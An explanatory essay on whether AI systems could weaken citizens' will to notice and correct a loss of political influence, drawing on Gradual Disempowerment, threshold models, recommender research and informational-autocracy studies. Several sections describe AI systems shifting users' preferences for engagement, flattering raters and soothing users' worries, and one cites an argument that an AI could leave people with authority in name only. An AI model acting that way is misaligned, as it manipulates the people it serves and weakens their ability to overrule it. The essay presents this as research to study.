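# Whether AI Systems Could Weaken Citizens' Will to Correct a Loss of Political Influence

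## How citizens notice, object to and organize against a loss of influence

Citizens who lose influence over the institutions that govern them can sometimes win it back by voting a government out, striking, suing, or marching until a ministry withdraws a decree. All of these depend on people wanting the correction enough to act. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to ask whether persuasive chatbots, software that selects news, personalized entertainment and AI companions could make people less likely to try. Someone might intend this, or it might be a side effect of products that companies built for other purposes.

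*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would see this happening and coordinate to stop it. They argue that companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on shaping policy and opinion, and that AI may also give states more influence over culture and behavior, which would make coordination harder.

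*Demand for political correction* means how inclined and able citizens are to notice a loss of influence, object to it and organize to reverse it. "Demand" has roughly its economic sense here. Elections, courts and a free press supply the means of correction, but they do little if nobody wants to use them. High demand does not guarantee correction, because a government can ignore or crush it.

### The three steps

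People have to notice a loss of influence before they can object to it, and they may lack the information to do so. Often nothing shows them the loss in the way a payslip shows a tax rise. In one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and how to interpret existing ones. Meanwhile, everything a citizen would normally check looks fine, because crime falls, public services improve and elections carry on as before.

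Someone who has noticed a loss of influence may still not object. She may think the change is wrong but have only a weak interest in correcting it, which competes with her job, her children and entertainment. Or her standard of what is acceptable may have changed, so that she sees nothing wrong with the same facts. A survey that asked only whether the arrangement is acceptable would detect the changed standard but not the weak interest.

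Even a determined objector achieves little alone. To organize, she needs other people to act with, a way to find them, and a reason to believe the effort will do any good. People who share a grievance can fail to organize simply because each believes nobody else minds.

The closest precedent for this sequence comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat 1981) divides the making of a legal dispute into naming (perceiving that one has suffered an injury), blaming (turning the injury into a grievance) and claiming (turning the grievance into a dispute). An experience can fail to become a dispute at any of these stages. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat wrote that lawsuits and informal disputes together account for a tiny fraction of the events that could have grown into disputes. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to the number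 of injuries, and by the same reasoning an absence of protest is weak evidence that no one has lost influence.

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat give two examples of how grievances depend on people's standards. Better-off consumers report more dissatisfaction with their purchases, and the three scholars attribute this to higher expectations rather than worse goods. At the turn of the twentieth century, before cash compensation for injuries was common, workers demanded radical improvements in industrial safety, and settled for a compensation system only because employers would not give way. Courts that now award money give people what they want, but institutions and media helped to form that want. Theorists of power go further and treat the shaping of wants as a form of power in itself. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat concede that the process is hard to document while it happens.

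The legal model fits politics imperfectly. An injured person can sue with only a lawyer's help, but correcting a loss of political influence nearly always takes many people, so organizing takes the place of claiming. The steps also do not always happen in order. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or cite the naming-blaming-claiming framework, describes a process that loops back on itself. This happens in politics too, where many people learn that there is something to object to by seeing a march. If AI weakened organizing, people would probably also be less likely to notice a loss of influence.

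### Four channels

AI reaches citizens in four ways, all of which Kulveit and colleagues discuss. The most familiar is conversation, such as asking a chatbot about a law or a candidate, or arguing with it. The second is selection of information, in which software selects the posts, articles or search results a person sees, or summarizes the day's news. The third is generated content, which includes AI-made songs, pictures, stories and videos, increasingly tailored to one viewer. The fourth is companionship, in which a person uses an AI system as a friend, romantic partner, mentor or therapist. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people seldom get as much patience and affection from one another as they would like, and AI systems can supply plenty of both.

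A single AI product can select information, converse, entertain and provide companionship. An assistant that summarizes the morning's news, for example, selects and writes what its user reads, can discuss it, and may also keep the user company late at night. These functions are worth separating because they affect different steps. Selection of information matters most for noticing, since people cannot react to what never reaches them. Conversation could change whether they object. Entertainment takes up hours, some of which might have gone to politics. AI companions could replace the friends and clubs through which organizers find recruits. Any of these effects could also be the opposite. For example, a chatbot that explains a bill in plain language helps its user notice what the bill does.

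Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure includes people who use it for any purpose, such as recipes or homework, so it measures ChatGPT's reach but not whether it changes users' politics.

### Kinds of influence and measures of its size

Four terms need fixed meanings, because writers on this subject often slide from one to another.

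*Persuasion* is changing what someone thinks or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. A chatbot that lays out the case against a new road, with cost estimates, is persuading. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) contrasts this with manipulation, which uses deception instead of such reasons. From here on, *deliberate manipulation* means influence that someone intends and that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A campaign would be doing this if it had the chatbot invent the cost estimates or play on a user's fear of losing the chatbot's companionship.

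*Preference drift* is a gradual, unintended change in what people want, caused by a system. Suppose engineers tune a video service only to keep people watching, and after three years its viewers care less about their town council than they otherwise would have. Drift can occur without false statements or bad intent, so it is hard to fit into laws and ethics codes that address one or the other.

*Acquiescence* means not opposing an arrangement for any reason, including satisfaction, fear, hopelessness, ignorance or wants that have been shaped to fit it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even autocratic regimes need some popular support or acquiescence to function. Support and acquiescence can look the same from the outside.

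Studies of these effects report their results in different units. *Percentage points* measure the gap between two percentages. If turnout falls from 60 percent to 57 percent, it falls by three percentage points, but the number of voters falls by 5 percent. On a *100-point scale*, respondents rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Simon cites a British experiment in which conversations with chatbots moved people by about 10 points on average. A shift of that size could move someone from 40, which is mild opposition, to 50, which is neutral.

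The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how spread out a group's answers are. Researchers express effects as fractions of the SD so they can compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 SD and a 2.5-point shift is 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the group past about 4 percent of the others.

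These figures are usually averages, so they don't show how the change is distributed, which can be decisive for collective action. An average shift of ten points might mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that most people didn't move while a few changed their minds completely.

### Why a small average change can matter

Suppose an AI product makes citizens very slightly less willing to join a protest. Whether that matters depends on how each citizen's decision affects the others'. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), provides the standard model of this. It covers choices where what a person stands to gain or lose by acting depends on how many others act. For example, joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because the chance of arrest falls. Strikes also get safer to join as they grow. A person's *threshold* is the number or share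 of others who must act before she would gain more than she would lose by joining them.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The window still gets broken, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with a single rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is risky to infer what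 individuals want from what the group does.

Let *F(x)* be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and *r(t)* the share who have joined by time *t*. At time *t + 1*, the participants are everyone whose threshold is at or below *r(t)*, so *r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*. Participation stops changing when *F(r) = r*.

Granovetter found the same kind of jump when he replaced that artificial row of thresholds with a bell curve averaging 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation (SD) of roughly 12.2. A shift in the average can have the same effect. With an SD of 13 and an average of 25, his equation yields a riot that almost everyone joins. If the average rises to 27, the riot stalls at three or four people. That two-point difference is about 0.15 SD, which most survey researchers would call a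 small effect.

Friendships can determine whether someone joins a riot, even when nobody's threshold has changed. A person with a threshold of 50 percent stays out if 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined. But if she knows 20 people there, 15 of whom have joined, and she gives each friend double weight, she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and she joins.

This model can represent each of the ways correction can fail. Someone who has not noticed a loss of influence has, in effect, a threshold that no crowd can meet. Weak interest or a changed standard raises the threshold. People also respond to the participation they can see, so a news feed that left out protests would have the same effect as a smaller crowd. Granovetter expressly set aside the question of where thresholds come from.

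Most real distributions of thresholds are less fragile than the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, call an even spread of thresholds empirically implausible and doubt that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, each person errs about 3 percent of the time on average, by joining too early or holding back. They drew groups of 100 from the bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. When everyone followed the thresholds strictly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody and the rest failed. With errors, the cascades reached practically everybody within about 25 rounds, because a few people joined on impulse and gave others the numbers they needed to join. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 rounds, while results for groups of ten remained erratic.

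For a whole electorate, then, the absence of one particular instigator should hardly matter, but a broad change in how much people care still could. Errors of this kind shift the tipping point but don't remove it. The crowd with an average threshold of 27 would probably riot after all, while one with a high enough average would not, and Macy and Evtushenko still found a zone in between where outcomes were very hard to predict. Inside that zone, a slight rise in thresholds can stop a movement and a slight fall can start one, but far outside it such small changes have little effect. Both papers use mathematics and simulation rather than counts of real crowds, so they show that a small average effect can have large consequences, but not how often it does.

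There are four main views on how AI could affect citizens' will to correct a loss of political influence. The first is that people's preferences drift, without anyone intending it, as they adapt to systems that companies built to please them, and their wish to correct the loss fades. The second is that those in power can win acquiescence without force by using AI to shape what citizens know about their rulers and expect of them. Skeptics answer that mass persuasion rarely works, because people often ignore political messages and seldom change their minds when they do pay attention. Others hold that AI makes citizens better able to object, because it gives them easy access to information, explanation and help with organizing.

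## The view that preferences drift without anyone intending it

Two arguments support the view that AI could wear down citizens' demand for political correction without anyone intending it. The first is about cultural evolution, and what happens to whole societies when ideas no longer need people to spread them. The second comes from computer science and deals with a single system and its user, in terms precise enough to work through with numbers. A reader can accept either argument and doubt the other.

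### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits, stories and values that compete for people to adopt them and pass them on. Some, such as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. This competition doesn't inherently favor human welfare. They argue that culture stayed tolerable because every idea depended on living people. Practices that made a community prosper gained followers as it grew, while practices that ruined a community tended to vanish when it lost out to its rivals. People could also steer culture deliberately by teaching, criticizing and moderating.

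AI could end culture's dependence on people. Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create the material and decide what to pass on. An AI system can write a pamphlet, choose who receives it and summarize it for another AI system. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in all its roles in cultural evolution. Ideas could then spread whether or not they benefited people.

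They expect this to change which ideas spread, with some gaining an advantage because AI systems can easily represent and reproduce them. Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

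Cultural change would also speed up. Even if human taste still decided what survived, AI systems could produce and test variants of a story, slogan or ideology much faster than people can, and so find ones that are both appealing and harmful. Societies learned slowly and painfully to be wary of mass spam, propaganda bots and addictive feeds, and they would have less time to learn to be wary of new harms.

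People who got their news, entertainment and advice through AI would have less say in where culture went next. This need not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever and reach wider audiences, yet remain marginal within modern states. Opting out would get harder as more of social life ran through AI. This matters for political correction mainly because culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. Citizens learn from the people and media around them how much say to expect over their government, and if they no longer learned to expect any, they would have no grounds for objecting.

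*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how preferences could drift through the workplace. People might rely on AI so heavily that the work they produce with it no longer expresses human values. If that work were still cheaper or better than what people produce alone, it would outcompete human work on efficiency, and the values in it would spread. Both assumptions could be false, but neither requires anyone to want the result.

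### Governments as a remedy

Kulveit and colleagues think that if governments tried to regulate a culture that had gone wrong, the problem would move to the state. A state that decides which cultural influences are acceptable gains power over how its citizens understand the world, which makes it harder for them to hold it to account. Giving citizens more control over the state would make it depend more on their wishes, which the culture has already shaped. People also can't count on the economy, culture and the state to correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both public attitudes and government policy.

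Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states concerns citizens' leverage, not their wishes. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and some of those people refuse orders. AI could generate the revenue, do the work of officials and soldiers, and help a state predict unrest and stop it early. Citizens could lose their leverage and still be angry about it. The comparison with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people, is more relevant to whether citizens would still want influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the view that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, citizens might lose interest in the same way.

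Kulveit and colleagues argue all of this by analogy and present no new data. The Sydney episode shows that a pattern of behavior can pass between AI models through text that people post, but not that any user's wants changed, and Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harm small. They also concede that culture's past dependence on human carriers is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen culture without that dependence.

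The weakest step in the argument is the inference that cultural selection will stop serving people once AI produces and transmits culture. As long as people choose what to watch and companies earn money from their attention, human taste still determines much of what spreads. That protects people only if their tastes stay the same, and companies that profit from attention may also profit from changing those tastes.

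### What a system gains by changing its users

A *recommender system* is software that picks which posts, videos or other items to show a user. Some companies train theirs by *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward (for a click, say) and adjusts to collect more. Engineers choose the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. A *myopic* system counts only the reward from the next step.

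In an invented example, a service shows a user either news or light video at each of 20 steps and is rewarded for each click. She clicks on news with probability 0.55, however often she sees it. She clicks on light video with probability 0.50 at first, but each showing raises this by 0.05, up to a ceiling of 0.90. Twenty news items yield 20 × 0.55 = 11 expected clicks. The first eight videos yield 0.50 + 0.55 + … + 0.85 = 5.4, and the other twelve yield 12 × 0.90 = 10.8, for a total of 16.2. A myopic system would show news, because 0.55 is more than 0.50. A system with a 20-step horizon would show video from the start, accepting 0.05 fewer expected clicks on the first showing to gain far more later.

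Whether the user is better off depends on which of her tastes do the valuing:

| Tastes used to value the items | 20 news items | 20 light videos |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at each step | 11 | 16.2 |
| Her first tastes | 11 | 10 |
| Her final tastes | 11 | 18 |

The service made a slight mistake in showing her video if we judge by her first tastes, but it did her a large favor if we judge by her final ones. We cannot settle by arithmetic which tastes should be the standard, a question a later section discusses.

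Her liking for news stayed at 0.55 throughout, so a survey that asked how much she enjoys news would find no change. But she has received no news for 20 steps, and she would not know if her town council had abolished itself at step 12.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control something only if the decision affects that thing and that thing affects the reward. In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants good test results must decide whether to put a lecture online. She may have an incentive to control attendance, because her decision changes attendance and attendance changes results. She has no incentive to control which students fall ill, because her decision doesn't affect that. In the click example, what the service shows affects the user's tastes, and those tastes affect what the user clicks,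 so the service can have an incentive to control them.

A system may still not act on it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) proposes a test for whether it does. The test compares the trained system with a hypothetical one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two would ever choose differently in the same situation, the real system is exploiting its influence. The far-sighted service in the example is doing so by this test, because the same training would have produced a service that showed news if the click rate for video had stayed at 0.50.

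Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, reports that Evans and Kasirzadeh got a simple learning system to tamper with preferences in simulation, once they assumed that people become more polarized after seeing opposing views. Sparr's own thesis concerns deliberate manipulation, and Sparr says it does not prove that such tampering happens on real platforms.

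Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the general case into mathematics. Let *θ(t)* be the user's state of mind at step *t*, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let *a(t)* be what the system does at that step. *R[θ, a]* is the value that a person in state *θ* places on action *a*. In slightly simplified notation, training pushes a recommender with horizon *H* to maximize the expected value of

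*R[θ(0), a(0)] + R[θ(1), a(1)] + … + R[θ(H − 1), a(H − 1)]*

The user's state of mind at the time determines each action's score. The system can therefore raise the total either by choosing actions that suit her current state of mind or by shifting her into one that gives higher scores. The second strategy can emerge without anyone programming it. Standard methods treat the user's preferences as fixed, even though the preferences behind her clicks change.

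In one example, a system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of these values over more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him, although he would have refused at the outset.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind and a one-way switch between them. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, the system has an incentive to make the switch when its horizon is long enough. This holds whether or not the switch is bad for the user, so the theorem would apply equally to a tutoring program that got a pupil to enjoy algebra. "Influence" here means only a departure from the *counterfactual baseline*,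 which is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had already simulated the effect in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started all their simulated users near the same point. The users followed an economic model of how people choose their tastes, and moved toward preferences they expected the service to satisfy more easily. They also chose less randomly in certain regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

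The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement and the myopic one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the myopic recommender scored higher, at 1.99 against −0.08. It also scored higher, at 2.01 against −1.09, when they used the preferences that users would have developed by seeing random recommendations. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

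These numbers show what can happen under favorable assumptions. The researchers chose a setup in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Real people's tastes may be harder to change than those of the artificial users. A later section covers this question with the experiments on unintended drift.

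Chatbots can acquire a similar incentive in a different way. Companies train them partly on ratings that people give after reading their answers. As Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2024, anything that wins the rater over then counts in the answer's favor, including flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

They also imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, an assistant that aims at her future satisfaction will soothe her, and she will end up content with her fast food. Someone who worries that her vote no longer counts might be just as easy to soothe, and soothing her would be easier than making her vote count.

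### Short horizons, departing users and rival services

Many systems may not plan far enough ahead for this to matter. In the click example, the two options tie at 1.65 clicks after three steps, so video yields more clicks only over a horizon of at least four. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but that a growing number optimized for long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

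A short horizon rules out some kinds of influence, but it is an unreliable safeguard. Suppose the myopic service in the example shows the user two videos at random to find out what she likes. Her click rate for video is now 0.60, so the service will show her video from then on without any foresight. A myopic system also keeps serving clickbait, because clickbait wins the next click and loses users' trust only later. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can therefore prevent one kind of unwanted influence while giving the system an incentive for another.

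Users can also leave, which gives a far-sighted system a reason not to annoy them. Suppose each video in the example carried a 4 percent chance that the user would quit for good, while news carried none. Twenty videos would then get about 10.9 clicks, slightly fewer than 20 news items. The incentive would shrink but not disappear, because showing news for eight steps and video for the last twelve would still get about 11.5. The larger problem is that people usually leave when they are dissatisfied, and the user in the example grows more satisfied. The risk of losing her therefore discourages clickbait more than it discourages giving her a new taste that she enjoys.

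If a rival service promised more news, she might switch at the start, when she prefers news, but after two videos she would rather stay. Kulveit and colleagues go further and count competition among the causes, because firms that resist handing work over to AI would lose out to firms that don't. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI system that aimed only at human welfare could leave people with authority in name only, because a welfare target barely penalizes taking away their power to overrule it.

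Still, competing services are not all alike, and many people pay for newspapers, so the preferences of part of the public would not drift. Even a small group like this could matter, because in Granovetter's model of crowds, a few people willing to act early can determine whether anyone else does.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for leaving out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to technology. In these scenarios, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides toward catastrophe while hardly anyone interprets what is happening, joins a movement or fights back.

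Jedlička lists several missing mechanisms. People act on what they believe is happening, as when a rumor of bankruptcy starts a run that ruins a sound bank, so expecting to lose control to AI could provoke resistance well before the loss. People also organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America has demanded rules on the use of AI. Institutions differ between the European Union, China and the United States, so AI is unlikely to spread the same way everywhere. Finally, psychologists have found that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to restore it, a response called *reactance*.

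Kulveit and colleagues do neglect these mechanisms, and they say little about revolt beyond suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. But people organize or feel reactance only after they notice a loss and mind it, and preference drift would make them less likely to notice or mind. The machine-breakers could see the machines, and reactance requires people to feel that they are losing a freedom. The user in the click example feels only that her feed keeps getting better.

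Differences between countries are a harder objection for Kulveit and colleagues to answer, because they do not depend on anyone in the affected country noticing a change. If one country restricted personalized feeds or AI companions and its neighbor did not, people could compare the two, and a loss of influence would be less likely to become global and permanent. Public argument about AI also offers some protection, because people who have heard that their tastes might drift can watch for it, though a change that feels like one's own choice is hard to notice.

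Jedlička expects some people to bond with AI companions and defend the companies that supply them, while others come to see the companions as controlling and turn against AI altogether. The public would then be divided rather than uniformly passive, and the two camps might well fight each other in politics.

Jedlička nevertheless concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. Unrest might also fail, and a government that suppressed it could become stronger and delay change for decades. The critique does not address the reward mechanism, which could keep changing individual users' preferences throughout such a quiet period. A longer quiet period would give preferences more time to drift before any unrest began.

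## The view that those in power can cultivate acquiescence without force

Preference drift can happen without anyone wanting it, but rulers have good reason to want citizens who don't object. Most twentieth-century dictators relied on fear. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many recent ones instead run *informational autocracies*, in which the ruler keeps power mainly by convincing citizens that he is competent, with little open violence. Their examples include Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, Vladimir Putin's Russia and Viktor Orbán's Hungary, and they regard Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as a pioneer.

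Guriev and Treisman write that at least some of today's dictators survive by removing people's desire to rebel, rather than by preventing rebellion, as others must. These informational autocrats mainly try to stop people from noticing that anything is wrong. They don't need to give citizens new goals and values, as Hitler and Stalin tried to do. Citizens still want a capable, public-spirited government, and they acquiesce because they believe they have one.

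### A ruler, an elite and a public

Guriev and Treisman also built a formal model of this. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. Living standards are higher on average under a competent ruler, so everyone prefers one. A small informed elite can tell which kind of ruler they have, but ordinary citizens cannot. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts and overthrows him.

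In *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), citizens judge the ruler by their own living standards, by state propaganda, and by what the elite tells them through independent media. The ruler can make propaganda more convincing, censor the media, buy the elite's silence (*co-optation*), or equip police to put down an uprising. All of these cost money that could have raised living standards, so a ruler who spends too much on hiding his incompetence reveals it through low living standards.

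Rulers have used all four. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. Orbán's government withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them vulnerable to takeover by its allies. Lee co-opted shareholders in Singapore's main media companies, so that company boards did the censoring for him.

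In Guriev and Treisman's model in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent ruler can stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large, and his reputation may grow even while living standards fall. He can substitute censorship for co-optation, or the reverse, because either one keeps the public from learning what the elite knows. Both make propaganda more useful. A ruler who relies on censorship shifts spending toward censorship and propaganda in hard times.

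Violence can damage an informational autocrat because it is evidence against him. In 2000, a tape that apparently implicated Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in a journalist's killing set off demonstrations that eventually led to the Orange Revolution. Guriev and Treisman therefore expect such rulers to hide the violence they do use, for example by charging opponents with embarrassing ordinary crimes.

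The kind of regime that emerges depends on the size of the informed elite and how easily the state can monopolize the media. In poor countries, repression often takes fewer resources than manipulation. In highly modern countries, the elite is usually too large to silence, and democracy is the only stable outcome. Countries in between can become either democracies or informational autocracies.

### How much lying citizens will tolerate

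Propaganda can fail even when nobody contradicts it, because citizens know that rulers lie. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), an economics paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, works out the limit on how far one party can persuade another. Its main example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, but the same reasoning applies to rulers.

Suppose that half of all rulers are competent, and that citizens acquiesce only if they think their own ruler is at least 60 percent likely to be competent. State television always reports good news under a competent ruler. Under an incompetent one, it reports good news with probability *q* and admits failure the rest of the time. Citizens know *q*. After good news, they put the probability that the ruler is competent at

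*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)*

This is at least 0.6 only if *q* is two thirds or less.

| Chance of good news under an incompetent ruler (*q*) | Citizens' belief in competence after good news | Share of all rulers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 67% |
| 2/3 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

If half of all rulers are competent, and citizens want better odds than that before accepting one, they would overthrow every ruler if there were no television. With honest television, they would accept the competent half. If television covered up two thirds of failures, they would also accept two thirds of the incompetent rulers, for a total of 83 percent of all rulers. If it covered up a larger share, good news would become so common that citizens would stop acting on it and overthrow even competent rulers.

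Citizens in this example reason correctly from what they see, and they know that 40 percent of the rulers they accept are incompetent. More generally, if a share *p* of rulers is competent and citizens require a probability *c*, higher than *p*, that a ruler is competent, the best propaganda gets a share *p/c* of rulers accepted. In the example, that share would fall to 62.5 percent if citizens required 80 percent, and the ruler would need no propaganda if they required only 50 percent. Lower expectations, which preference drift could produce, would therefore help a ruler as much as better propaganda would.

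The example assumes that the ruler cannot secretly change *q*. If he could, he would have television lie every time, citizens would expect this, and the broadcasts would be worthless to him. A broadcaster with some real independence is therefore more useful to a ruler than a mouthpiece.

A rival news source reduces the share of rulers that citizens accept only if it exposes more than a third of the incompetent ones. If a newspaper exposes exactly a third and never attacks a competent ruler, citizens still accept 83 percent of rulers. Television can then lie about every incompetent ruler, because the newspaper's silence makes the good news more believable. If the newspaper exposes half of the incompetent rulers, citizens accept 75 percent of all rulers, and if it exposes nine in ten, they accept 55 percent.

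The ruler does best if he can censor the newspaper secretly. Citizens who believe it would expose half of all incompetent rulers find its silence reassuring. When television reports only good news, they put the chance that the ruler is competent at 67 percent, and every ruler stays in power. Censorship therefore removes the limit on propaganda only when citizens do not know about it.

### The record of recent dictators

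Guriev and Treisman looked for signs of hidden censorship in data from 2006 to 2017 from the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used university graduates as a rough proxy for the informed elite. Where the press was free, graduates and other people agreed on how free it was. As actual press freedom fell, graduates became less likely than others to call the media free, and the gap reached almost 8 percentage points. Graduates in authoritarian states also approved of their leaders less than other people did, although they were more satisfied with their own lives.

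This fits the theory, but graduates might know no more than other people and disapprove of autocrats because they care more about political freedom. The gap is also only 8 points, so many people without degrees know that the state censors their news.

The decline in violence is much larger. Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power in nondemocracies after 1945 and stayed for at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62 percent presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent in the 2000s group. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent of the 1970s group to 16 percent of the 2000s group. Civil wars have also become rarer, but the recent fall in killings is even steeper among dictators who faced no civil war or major insurgency. Better reporting by human rights groups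 should have made recent rulers look worse, so the true decline may be greater.

Dictators' speeches differ in the same way. Guriev and Treisman counted words about violence, economic performance and public services in speeches to the general public by seven openly violent dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders.

| Percentage of words about | Openly violent dictators | Informational autocrats | Democratic leaders |
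|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Economic performance | 0.99 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| Public services | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Stalin's public addresses used violent words about as often as the prosecutor's closing argument in the war crimes trial of the Serb leader Radovan Karadzic. Lee's sounded almost like an International Monetary Fund briefing. The sample is small and limited to leaders whose speeches Guriev and Treisman could find.

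This is good evidence that dictators have become less violent and now present themselves as competent managers, but weaker evidence that citizens acquiesce because they believe that image. Guriev and Treisman name other likely reasons for the fall in violence, including the human rights movement, the end of the Cold War and economies that depend on skilled people who can leave. To find out how much information matters, researchers have to change what people can read and measure the effect.

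### Free access that students did not use

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited 1,807 students from two universities in Beijing in late 2015 and set aside 331 who already paid for software to get around China's internet censorship. They gave about two thirds of the other 1,476, chosen at random, free use of such software for 18 months. The software took less than a minute to set up and logged the foreign websites that students visited.

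Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some students to read foreign news. They sent newsletters about blocked news sites for the first two months and ran four quizzes over the next two. Students earned $2.50 for a correct answer to each quiz, and could find the answer within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. In all, 313 students got access alone, 650 got access and encouragement, 328 got encouragement without access, and 185 got neither.

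Access alone had almost no effect. Chen and Yang report that only 55 percent of these students activated the software, while 86 percent of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Those who actively used the software did so for Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

Unlike the newsletters, the quizzes changed this. After the payments ended, encouraged students still spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than students with access alone. The difference is small, but paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. The students read more in weeks when the paper carried more news that Chinese outlets omitted, such as the Panama Papers leak in April 2016. When the free subscription ended, about 23 percent paid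 to renew it. Not all of them were paying for news, because nearly 21 percent of students with access alone also intended to renew.

Reading foreign news led the students to learn more about censored events, trust the government less, expect slower economic growth and more often want changes in China's institutions. On a ranking that combined all these outcomes, the median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the ranking follows a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. These students also became more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to protest.

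Knowledge also spread little between students. When one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate became about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the student population. In the model, free access for many more students would have left most of them uninformed, but access combined with encouragement for everyone would have informed them all. Censorship was therefore robust while few people wanted the missing news, but could fail if more people came to want it.

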